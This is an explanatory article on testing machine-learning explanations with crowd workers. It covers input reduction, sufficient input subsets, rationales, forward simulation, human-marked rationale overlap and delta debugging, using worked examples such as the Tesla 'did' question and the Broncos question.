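# Testing machine explanations on people: crowd-worker comparisons of original and reduced inputs

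## What a reduced input is and why people are asked to read it

A reduced input is what remains of an input to a machine-learning model after someone deletes words or pixels from it and the model still gives the same answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave a question-answering model a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the passage, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla used the money for his experiments in Colorado Springs. The model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments". The researchers then kept removing unimportant words from the question, leaving the passage unchanged, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They ended up with only the word "did". The model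 still gave the same answer to this one-word question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

No one given only the passage and the word "did" could say what to look for. Researchers measure this gap between people and models using crowd workers, who do short paid tasks on online platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Lancers. The researchers delete most of an input without changing the model's answer, then ask the workers whether they can still find that answer in what is left.

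### Predictions, confidence and the correct answer

The simplest model to test in this way is a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. For an input x, it computes a probability f(y | x) for every label y. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the model's confidence in it. The model in the Tesla example, the Document Reader of a system called DrQA, works similarly, but its labels are positions in the passage. One classifier picks the word where the answer begins, and another picks the word where it ends.

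A model's confidence can differ greatly from how often it is right. Feng and colleagues attribute results like the 0.91 to this mismatch, since the model had not been trained to lower its confidence on inputs that have no sensible answer. Datasets for these tasks also supply a gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. The prediction and the gold label match in the Tesla example, but when they differ, it is unclear which one people should be expected to recognise.

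Feng and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in two other tasks, textual entailment and answering questions about pictures. In textual entailment, a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. One premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the model labelled the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis was just "dancing", the model gave the same label with a confidence of 0.706. A person would more likely say that the premise implies dancing. In the picture task, "What color is the flower?" shrank to "flower?" and the model still answered "yellow". That fragment is easier to interpret than "did", because someone looking at a yellow flower might well guess that the question is about its colour. Because fragments vary in this way, a researcher's own impression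 of a few striking ones is a poor guide to the rest.

All three models date from 2017. Large deletions can also leave the output of current language models unchanged, although the evidence concerns other kinds of text. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a search for removable text in few-shot prompts (prompts that contain a handful of worked examples) cut 65.3% of the characters on average without changing the content of the output. For Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, the cut reached 87.3%. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words by a fixed rule. They stripped questions first of function words such as articles and prepositions, then of everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, and then of still more. Accuracy fell as the rule became stricter across the eight models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two findings are compatible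 because a search can find a lot of deletable text, while a fixed rule soon removes words needed for a correct answer. Only the search yields reduced inputs, since a reduced input must leave the output unchanged. Closer to the Tesla case, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed from the text.

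### Explaining an answer by pointing at the input

The leftover words are of interest because pointing at words is one of the common ways to explain a model's answer. A saliency method gives each word or pixel a score for its contribution to that answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the result as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), with one score for each of the n units of text in the input. The most direct way to get the scores is to delete one word at a time and record how far the confidence falls:

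importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

If removing a word lowered the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, that word would score 0.5. Other methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the confidence responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to a single input, records the outputs, and fits a much simpler model to them. The simpler model's weights are the scores.

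These methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation between explanations below 0.5. They attribute much of the disagreement to unstated choices in each method, such as what it means for a word to be "absent". Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, compared the forty top-scored words that seven methods picked from 100 film reviews. LIME shared fewer than a third of its words with any of the other six. Anyone choosing among these methods can reasonably ask whether the words a method picks mean anything to a reader.

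If the remaining words are the reason for the answer, a person who reads only those words should be able to reach the answer too. The crowd-worker comparisons test this expectation. Lu and colleagues reason that a better saliency method gives higher scores to more important words, so people should be able to infer a text's label from a few of its top-scored words.

The inference from "these words are the reason" to "a person can use them" holds only if the model uses words roughly as people do. A model might rely on a regularity in its training data that no reader would notice, and then the leftover words would be its real reason but still look like nonsense. So when people cannot use the words, either the words were not the reason for the answer, or they were a kind of reason people do not recognise.

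Feng and colleagues trained the model further to give low-confidence predictions on reduced inputs, then repeated the reduction on the Tesla question. This time the reduction stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. A person can answer that fairly easily from the passage.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used.

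In one of their examples, a classifier labels a film review negative, and a second program, trained to imitate explanations written by people, adds that the reviewer found the plot dull. Readers may find this convincing, but nothing in the second program's training ties its explanation to whatever led the classifier to choose "negative". The explanation is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

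An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If "did" is all that the DrQA model needs from the question, then "did" is an accurate report about the model, but it convinces nobody. Feng and colleagues regard their fragments as closer to adversarial examples, inputs that bring out a model's odd behaviour, than to explanations of the original prediction. Crowd workers who read a reduced input provide evidence about its plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness.

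### What the workers read

Three sorts of material suit the test, and they differ in how firmly they are tied to the model's answer.

Input reduction repeatedly removes the least important word and stops before the model's answer would change, so the remaining fragment always yields the original prediction. *What made you do this?* (2018) introduced the sufficient input subset, which must also keep the model's confidence high. It is a minimal set S of features for which f(x_S) ≥ τ, where f is the model's confidence in the original prediction, x_S is the input with everything outside S masked, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets in advance. The fragment "dancing" would not have qualified at τ = 0.9, since the model's confidence was only 0.706. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applied the definition to images, with pixels as the features.

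A rationale is the part of an input that a model selects, or a person marks, as the reason for an answer. In some models, one component selects words and a second predicts the label from those words alone. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built such a model with rationales of adjustable length, from 10% to 50% of the text, and had Mechanical Turk workers guess the sentiment of film reviews from the rationales alone. When a person marks the rationale, the model's prediction need not depend on it, and the model might answer quite differently if it saw only those words.

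The top-scored words of a saliency method have the same weakness. The method ranks words while the model is processing the whole text, and Lu and colleagues' procedure doesn't check what the model would predict from the top five or ten alone. One item in their task shows a worker ten words of a negative review in their original positions, with a dot in place of every hidden word. The worker decides whether the review was negative or positive, or chooses "I don't know". This item is fairly easy because one of the ten words is "Poor". *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) had already evaluated saliency methods for images with crowd workers.

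### The basic design

One group of workers answers from the original inputs, and different people answer from the reduced ones, because a worker who has read the full Tesla question cannot forget it when shown only "did". Feng and colleagues made this comparison with 200 examples for each task, and people did much worse on the reduced versions.

A drop of this kind is hard to interpret alone, since people who see fewer words will usually do worse whichever words they see. Hence the random-deletion control: the researcher takes the same original and removes words at random until it is as short as the reduced version. Write A for the share of correct answers in each condition. Two differences then matter:

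- A(original) − A(reduced) is what people lose when they see only the fragment.
- A(reduced) − A(random) is what the choice of words contributes once length is equal.

If the second difference is close to zero, the words that preserved the model's answer help a person no more than randomly chosen words. Guessing also sets a floor for all three scores. With two equally common labels, a worker who understands nothing will still be right about half the time.

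### Where this sits among ways to evaluate explanations

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation, which includes crowd-worker tests of reduced inputs, gives a simplified task to people who may have no special training. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and computes a score as a proxy for explanation quality.

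Automated scores are by far the cheapest of these, but the Tesla example shows what they can miss. One common score, sufficiency, measures how far a model's confidence drops when it sees only the part of the input that the explanation selects. A smaller drop is better. For "did" the drop is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which means that confidence rises, so a meaningless question counts as an excellent explanation. Other automated scores compare the selected words with words that people marked beforehand. "Did" would presumably score badly there, but these scores measure only agreement with the marked words, not whether the selected words are useful to anyone.

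Tests with experts avoid this problem. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), professional fraud analysts reviewed card transactions with mid-range risk scores, which a bank neither approves nor declines automatically. Such a study comes close to the conditions of actual use, but it requires working analysts and a realistic copy of their job, and its result may not apply to other jobs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes such studies as rare in its field for these reasons.

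Few researchers test explanations on people, even though crowd workers are relatively easy to find and cheap to hire. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, included some form of human study.

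Lay readers can misjudge explanations in specialist fields. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a lay person even though a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Film reviews and questions about short passages are safer material for crowd workers because reading them takes no professional training.

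## Choosing the question to put to people

A researcher who shows workers ten words from a film review must decide what to ask. Workers could say whether the review was positive, predict the label a model gave it, compare the ten words with another set of ten, or rate how well the words explain the model's label. The researcher could also show the whole review and ask workers to mark the important words. These tasks measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

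### Doing the task from what is shown

The most direct option is to give people the model's own task. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, did this with Mechanical Turk workers and a small neural network that classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They chose reviews on which the model's confidence exceeded 0.9. Workers saw only the three words or short phrases that an explanation method had ranked highest, then guessed the review's class and said whether they were confident. The method gained 1 point for a confident correct guess and 0.5 for an unconfident one, lost the same amounts for wrong guesses, and scored zero for "no preference".

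"Correct" could mean that a person's guess matches the gold label or that it matches the model's prediction. The two differ only on items the model gets wrong. On those items, a faithful explanation should lead people to the model's wrong answer, so scoring against the gold label penalizes the explanation for being accurate. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni scored against the prediction and chose their 100 reviews so that the model had misclassified half of them.

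Words chosen by LIME scored an average of 0.74 on the reviews the model got right and 0.64 on the ones it got wrong. People usually arrived at the model's answer in both cases. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the network and divides it among the words, scored 0.26 and −0.01. Random words scored 0.10 and 0.02.

There are only two classes, so anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction agrees with the gold label. Scoring the same guesses against the gold label would flip the sign of every score on the misclassified half of the reviews. LIME's average would drop from 0.69 to (0.74 − 0.64)/2 = 0.05, about what random words would get, and LRP would score higher, at 0.135. The effect is this large only because the model misclassified half the reviews. If it had misclassified one in ten, LIME would still score about 0.60 against the gold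 label, and LRP about 0.24.

Some researchers avoid the choice by keeping only items the model gets right, as Shen and colleagues did in their reader study. This makes the score unambiguous, but it excludes the predictions that most need explaining. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that a convincing explanation of a wrong prediction can help people see the model's weakness and write new training examples to correct it.

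The gold label is the better target when the purpose is to help people catch the model's mistakes. In another of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tasks, workers saw a review's predicted class, the predicted probability (below 0.7), and fragments for and against the prediction, then guessed the review's actual class. Agreement with the model would mean little here, since workers could copy the prediction. Workers mostly went along with the model, whichever fragments they saw. Against the gold label, all nine methods, including the two random baselines, scored between 0.47 and 0.60 on the Amazon reviews the model got right and between −0.40 and −0.55 on those it got wrong.

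For reduced inputs, the model's answer is the natural target because the reduction preserves it. Researchers can also record the gold label and report both scores with no extra effort, provided that workers never see the model's prediction.

### Predicting the model's answer

In forward simulation, people predict what the model will answer rather than judge what is true. People shown the fragment "dancing" from Feng and colleagues' entailment example would probably answer "implied" if asked to judge the truth, but if they had watched the model handle similar fragments, they might correctly predict that it would answer "contradiction".

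A model makes a prediction ŷ = f(x), and an explanation method computes an explanation e from x, ŷ and f. A person then sees x and e and guesses ŷ. The score is the share of correct guesses. People may guess well without any explanation, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a baseline in which people saw the same examples without explanations. The gain over this baseline measures what the explanation adds.

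The method computes e from the prediction that people have to guess, so an explanation can reveal the prediction without helping anyone understand how the model works.

This seems to have happened in the largest recent study of this kind. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, analysed the answers of 335 people from Prolific, after excluding 165 others who failed a comprehension check. Each item was a table row rather than a text, and gave five attributes of a wine, a person or a patch of forest. A classifier had assigned each row one of two labels. One group never saw an explanation. Another saw importance bars, which show how much each attribute supported the prediction but not which label it favoured. A third saw attribution bars, whose colour also shows which label each attribute favoured.

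Each participant completed two sessions, both of which began with ten practice cases with feedback. The test cases had no feedback. Participants who had practised with explanations predicted the label for 18 test cases with the bars and 18 without them. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Explanation in practice | Explanation in the test | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
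|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution bars | Shown | 0.858 | 0.947 | 0.838 |
| Importance bars | Shown | 0.801 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| Attribution bars | Hidden | 0.797 | 0.566 | 0.667 |
| Importance bars | Hidden | 0.737 | 0.586 | 0.691 |
| None | None | 0.684 | 0.580 | 0.613 |

Attribution bars seem to work very well while people can see them. A preliminary study, in which 20 students thought aloud as they worked, suggests how people used them. All the students who saw the bars ended up adding them up for each label and choosing the label with the larger total. This method requires no knowledge of wine or forests and hardly any knowledge of the classifier. When people who had seen the bars worked without them on Forest Cover, their accuracy was 0.566, slightly below that of people who had never seen an explanation.

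Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend of "sustained learning", meaning that people who had practised with an explanation did significantly better than people who had not when neither group was shown one. Their significance tests support this in only one of the six comparisons (two kinds of bar on three datasets), the one for importance bars on Wine Quality. On Adult Income the averages point the same way, but the differences are not significant.

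Tests on text should avoid formatting that gives the answer away. If red highlights mark words that favour "negative" and blue ones mark words that favour "positive", workers can answer by counting colours without reading the words. Reduced inputs avoid this problem if the remaining words are all formatted the same way.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee understanding either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time-series plots, a task where general knowledge doesn't help. A highlighted region of each plot served as the explanation. Each group saw highlights that overlapped the region that determined the AI's answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no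 lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Forward simulation can therefore miss quite large differences in how correct explanations are. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of the accurate predictors described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

### Language models in place of people

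People need practice before they can predict a model's output, which makes forward simulation slow and expensive. Some researchers use language models instead of people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested several kinds of explanation using only models as simulators. GPT-5-mini made the main predictions, and DeepSeek-R1 served as a check.

Hong and Roth used counterfactual simulation, which is related to forward simulation. The simulator received a question about a Wikipedia passage, a smaller model's answer and, in one condition, an explanation of that answer. It then predicted how the smaller model would answer a different question about the same passage. They built 1,204 such pairs of questions and tested explanations of answers from three smaller models.

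Some of the explanations were verbalised attributions. An attribution method ranked the parts of the passage by their influence on the answer, and a fixed template put the highest-ranked part into words. For example, one question asked who had patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The sentence version quoted the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent as the one the model mainly relied on. The single-word version gave "Arthur" as the most important token.

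Hong and Roth also tested whether the ranking mattered by replacing the highest-ranked sentence with a random one for Llama-3-8B, one of the smaller models. The highest-ranked sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 percentage points over no explanation, compared with 4.5 points for a random sentence. Single words were almost no help, whether they were chosen by the method or at random.

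The comparison follows the same logic as a random-deletion control, and the gap is large, but its cause is less clear. The simulator prompts in the paper's appendix do not include the passage, so a quoted sentence supplied facts as well as an explanation. The random sentence only partly corrects for this. Many questions in the dataset are close variants of others, so a sentence that mattered for one may also help with the next. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the highest-ranked sentence added only 3.9 points, and the two simulators made the same prediction on just 29% of the items in that condition. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such simulators match people, so their result is not evidence about what crowd workers can do, though it is a good reason to try whole sentences on them.

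### Comparing and rating explanations

A quicker method is to show people two reduced versions of an input and ask which they prefer, as Feng and colleagues did with reduced and randomly cut inputs. The question needs no correct answer, and participants need no training. However, people can prefer one of two useless fragments, so their preference doesn't show that anyone could recover the model's answer from the version they chose.

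Preferences can also depend on things that have little to do with the explanation. In a related task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed workers an Amazon review with the evidence from two classifiers highlighted and asked which classifier was more reasonable. One classifier was clearly worse because its training had stopped after one pass through the data. No explanation method helped workers spot it significantly better than random highlighting did. Agreement among workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.05, compared with 0.27 when workers guessed the class of a review from fragments. Across the study's two datasets, people tended to favour the explanation with more fragments when the quality was similar, and some participants penalised fragments that ran across the end of a sentence. A fair comparison of two reduced inputs should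 at least keep them the same length.

Ratings have a similar weakness, and they depend heavily on how the scale is worded. Hase and Bansal describe an earlier study whose scale focused on conciseness, running from "no explanation" to "concise explanation". They instead asked users how well an explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour. That is closer to what researchers want to know, but people may be unable to judge it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings correlated with how accurately they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings are therefore better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is useful.

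### Marking the important words

The remaining option is to have people mark the words that justify an answer, then compute how far their choice overlaps with the model's. One set of marks can serve for any number of models. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with human-marked rationales for this purpose. The usual overlap measures are:

- **Precision**: the share of the model's words that people also marked.
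- **Recall**: the share of the words people marked that the model also selected.
- **F1**: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

A person reading the review "The plot drags but the lead actor is simply wonderful" might mark four words: "lead", "actor", "simply" and "wonderful". A model might select five: "plot", "but", "actor", "is" and "wonderful". Both sets contain "actor" and "wonderful", so the model's precision is 2/5 = 0.40, its recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and its F1 is 0.44.

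Suppose that another model selects "the lead actor is simply". Three of its five words match, so precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 rises to 0.67. Yet a reader can't tell from these words whether the review is positive, while "plot but actor is wonderful" leaves little doubt. Overlap treats all marked words as equally important, even though a reader may depend on just one of them.

An accurate model's rationales can still overlap little with the words people marked. Shen and colleagues report that LimitedInk, their model with adjustable rationale length, reached an F1 of 0.90 at classifying film reviews, measured by comparing predicted labels with gold labels. Its rationales had an F1 of only 0.34 against the human-marked words, with a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.50. DeYoung and colleagues found that individual annotators of film reviews reached an F1 of 0.80 against the majority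 marking, although this score is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own marks count towards the majority.

Shen and colleagues consider their overlap scores comparable to those of earlier models, which had F1 scores between 0.23 and 0.28 on the same reviews. But the LimitedInk rationales contained half the text of each review. A random half would on average also contain half of the marked words, so a recall of 0.50 does not show agreement. Still, people who read these rationales guessed the sentiment more accurately than people who read the same number of random words.

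Low overlap with the words people mark doesn't prove that a rationale is poor. The model may have used different words from the ones people would use, in which case a faithful rationale should differ from theirs. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni make this point and add that a mismatch may also come from the model's inaccuracy rather than the explanation method. DeYoung and colleagues note that annotators often mark only enough evidence to justify the answer, so a model can lose precision by selecting good evidence that they left unmarked. To reduce this problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller marks for some test sets, including the film reviews.

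Human marks also may not deserve to be the standard. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), a rationale that resembles a human one may still score poorly on sufficiency and on comprehensiveness, which tests whether it includes all the relevant information.

*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) gives a reason to look at recall separately from F1, which gives missing and superfluous words the same weight. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the language model BERT answered 68% of questions correctly from the full text and 74% from the human rationales alone. Randomly dropping about 40% of the rationale words eliminated this advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words reduced accuracy much less. These results don't show whether human readers tolerate superfluous words as well as BERT did.

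Human rationales can also leak the label, revealing the answer through something other than the meaning of the words. Carton and colleagues trained BERT on both full texts and human rationales from e-SNLI, a textual-entailment dataset, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy from the rationales alone. They attribute this to probable leakage. According to DeYoung and colleagues, e-SNLI's annotators had different instructions for each label. They had to mark at least one word in the premise if it implied the hypothesis, and at least one word in both texts if the two contradicted each other. For "neutral" pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A premise with no marked words therefore indicates "neutral", whatever the words are.

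A crowd worker could learn the same trick after a few items with feedback. If a study uses human rationales as the benchmark for reduced inputs, those rationales would then look easier to understand than their words are. Giving annotators the same marking rules for every label would remove this cue.

| Question put to people | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What is the answer, judging from what you see? | Whether people can do the task from the remaining words | The result depends on whether the score uses the gold label or the model's answer |
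| What will the model answer? | Whether people can anticipate the model | The explanation may give the answer away, and people can predict well while misunderstanding the model |
| Which of these two versions is better? | Relative preference | Both versions may be useless, and length or formatting can decide the choice |
| How good is this explanation? | Plausibility | Ratings may not track what people can do with the explanation |
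| Which words are important? | Overlap between the model's words and people's | A model can have good reasons that people did not mark |

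## Producing the reduced inputs

Different ways of removing words from a question can leave different fragments, some much easier to read than others. The procedure therefore affects how well crowd workers do, regardless of the model.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues start from the deletion score described earlier, known as the leave-one-out score. For the word xᵢ in an input x, they write it as

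g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where y is the model's prediction and x₋ᵢ is the input without that word. Input reduction then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its prediction y.
2. Compute g for every remaining word.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. If the model still predicts y, go back to step 2. If it doesn't, restore the word and stop.

The reduction does not use the gold label. For questions about a passage, the model has to pick exactly the same stretch of text as it did for the original input.

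Step 2 is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for each remaining word. Cutting a ten-word question to one word takes 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 runs. Feng and colleagues use a gradient approximation instead:

g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Its product with the gradient estimates how far the confidence would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the model score all the words at once, and the ten-word question needs nine such pairs. Feng and colleagues report that the approximation selected the same words for removal as the exhaustive calculation, even though a slope-based estimate is reliable only for small changes and removing a whole word isn't one.

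Always deleting the lowest-scored word can lead to a dead end while a different deletion would have allowed the search to continue. Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest fragments they could find, so they added beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions in play. At each step it considers deleting any of the b lowest-scored words, where

b = max(1, min(k, L − 3))

The number of candidates for deletion depends on L, the current number of words, up to a maximum k, set at 5. An input of eight or more words has five candidates, one of six words has three, and one of four words or fewer has one. On average, the questions about passages shrank to 2.27 words, the entailment hypotheses to 1.50, and the questions about pictures to 2.30.

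Feng and colleagues describe the shortest fragments as potentially the most meaningless. Their workers therefore saw something close to the worst case, and a longer fragment that also preserved the answer might have been readable. The search often ends with several equally short fragments of the same input, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing which to show.

Ready-made code can differ from the published procedure. TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, includes a recipe based on Feng and colleagues' paper, but the recipe uses greedy search instead of beam search and never deletes stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "on"). It could not have reduced the Tesla question to "did", because it would have kept "on".

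### The Broncos question

One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows a question after each deletion. In the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The two confidence values are for the start and the end of the answer.

| Question | Confidence (start, end) | Next word removed |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
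| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

The model answers "Stanford University" every time. A person can no longer answer the question after the first deletion, because the passage gives a practice site for each of two teams and the eight remaining words, out of nine, don't show which team is meant. The deleted word is the one a reader can't do without, but the model gave it the lowest score.

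A leave-one-out heatmap of the full question would have shown this by leaving "Broncos" unhighlighted. Feng and colleagues point out that the heatmap does not show the problem when it appears only after a few harmless deletions.

### Why the surviving words can rank low at the start

A heatmap shows word scores computed once, on the full sentence. Input reduction recomputes the scores after every deletion, and they can change dramatically. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the question is what company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. At the second step, "advertisement" was the most important word. After one more deletion it was the least important, so input reduction removed it next.

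The opposite can happen when either of two words is enough to support the prediction. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and a model labels it positive with a confidence of 0.95. Removing either word alone lowers the confidence to 0.94, so each scores only 0.01, but removing both lowers it to 0.55. If "film" scores 0.03, a one-time ranking places it above both words. Input reduction deletes "superb" and recalculates the scores. "Wonderful" now scores 0.94 − 0.55 = 0.39, so it survives despite being at the bottom of the original ranking.

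Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, a method for shortening prompts, derive a bound that separates these two effects. Let h(D) be the harm from deleting a set D of q words. The interaction between two words is h({i, j}) − h({i}) − h({j}), which is 0.40 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.38 for "superb" and "wonderful". If no pair ever interacts by more than γ, whatever else is missing, and if the harm from deleting any single word is at most C times its saliency score sᵢ, then

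h(D) ≤ C · Σ sᵢ + (γ/2) · q(q − 1)

where the sum runs over the deleted words. Deleting the lowest-scored words makes the sum as small as possible but has no effect on the last term, which grows with the number of pairs. Ten deletions involve 45 pairs and twenty involve 190. Raiyan and colleagues do not estimate C or γ, so the bound can't tell anyone how many words are safe to delete. It does explain why a one-time ranking becomes less trustworthy as the cuts get deeper.

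### Sufficient input subsets for images

Nobody can delete a pixel and close the gap, so image studies replace it with a neutral value. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* uses the mean value over all images, on the assumption that this tells a trained classifier least. The search itself comes from *What made you do this?*, which applied it to text, images and genomic data:

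1. **Backward selection.** Starting from the full image, mask the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. Repeat until the whole image is blank, and record the order.
2. **Restoration.** Starting from the blank image, bring pixels back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold τ. The restored pixels are a sufficient input subset.
3. **Further subsets.** Mask those pixels in the original image and search again. Stop when what remains can no longer reach τ.

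*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) sets out the conditions for a full collection of subsets S₁, …, S_N. Each must be a sufficient input subset, and the features outside all the subsets must fall below τ. If a collection has several members, the model has several grounds for the same answer, any of which would be enough. The overinterpretation study used one subset per image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, so each picture it analysed represents only one of the possible grounds.

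Backward selection needs about p²/2 runs of the model for an image with p pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, that is roughly half a million runs, which took 30 to 60 seconds. The ImageNet images had 89,401 pixels each, so finding a single subset would have required about four billion runs.

The batched gradient version avoids most of this work. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence, for all pixels at once. It then masks the 100 pixels whose removal should lower the confidence least, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An ImageNet photograph takes about 895 gradient computations, and ten graphics processors handled 32 photographs in one or two minutes. The model's confidence on the resulting subset always reaches τ because the algorithm checks it, but the subset may be larger than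 one found pixel by pixel.

With τ = 0.99, the CIFAR-10 subsets contained less than 5% of the image on average, or about 50 pixels. The ImageNet subsets averaged 9.1% of the image with τ = 0.9.

How the code breaks ties between pixels with equal effects also affects what such a subset looks like. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the remaining pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge, which the researchers traced to their tie-breaking method. The batched version also produced subsets concentrated at the edges of CIFAR-10 images. All these subsets were sufficient for the model, but recognising an image from a strip of its border is a different task for a person than recognising it from pixels scattered across it.

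### Delta debugging

Input reduction needs the model's probabilities, and its faster version also needs gradients. Delta debugging needs only the model's prediction. Programmers use it to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) used it to find the part of a program that preserves a model's prediction.

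The algorithm splits the input into two chunks and tries each alone. If one of them preserves the prediction, the algorithm discards the rest and starts again from that chunk. If neither does, it tries leaving out one chunk at a time. If that also fails, it doubles the number of chunks and tries again, until each chunk contains a single unit. Suppose a model needs only the third and eighth words of an eight-word sentence. No half or quarter preserves the prediction alone, but the sentence without its first quarter does. The algorithm drops the first two words, then the fifth and sixth, then the fourth, then the seventh.

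The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining unit would change the prediction. It need not be the shortest possible, because removing two units together might still preserve the prediction. When there are three or more labels, input reduction doesn't guarantee even 1-minimality, because it stops when deleting the lowest-scored word changes the prediction, even though deleting another word might have preserved it.

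Rabin and colleagues tested models such as Code2Vec, which predicts a method's name from its code. The algorithm shortened one input, an Android method called `onCreate`, character by character to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate ();}`. Code2Vec accepts only syntactically valid code, so the algorithm skipped invalid versions. The shortened method lost almost everything that would tell a programmer what it does, but it kept the call to `onCreate`, and a person could guess the name from that.

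The model's score for `onCreate` did not fall steadily. It was 0.62 after 15 steps, 0.46 after 18, 0.86 after 27 and 0.79 at the end. A search that stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5 would have left a much longer fragment. The search for sufficient input subsets avoids this problem by reducing the input to a blank before it starts restoring features.

### Keeping the top words or training a model to select them

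The simplest way to shorten a text is to score its words once and keep the top k percent. Raiyan and colleagues give the example "The movie was good, and I liked it very much", which has eleven tokens (the units a model splits text into, here the words and the comma). Keeping 35% leaves "movie good liked much". This reads well, but the procedure doesn't check whether the model still gives the same answer. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, the scores come from a different model than the one that gives the answer, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, which is a tiny fraction of the size of current language models.

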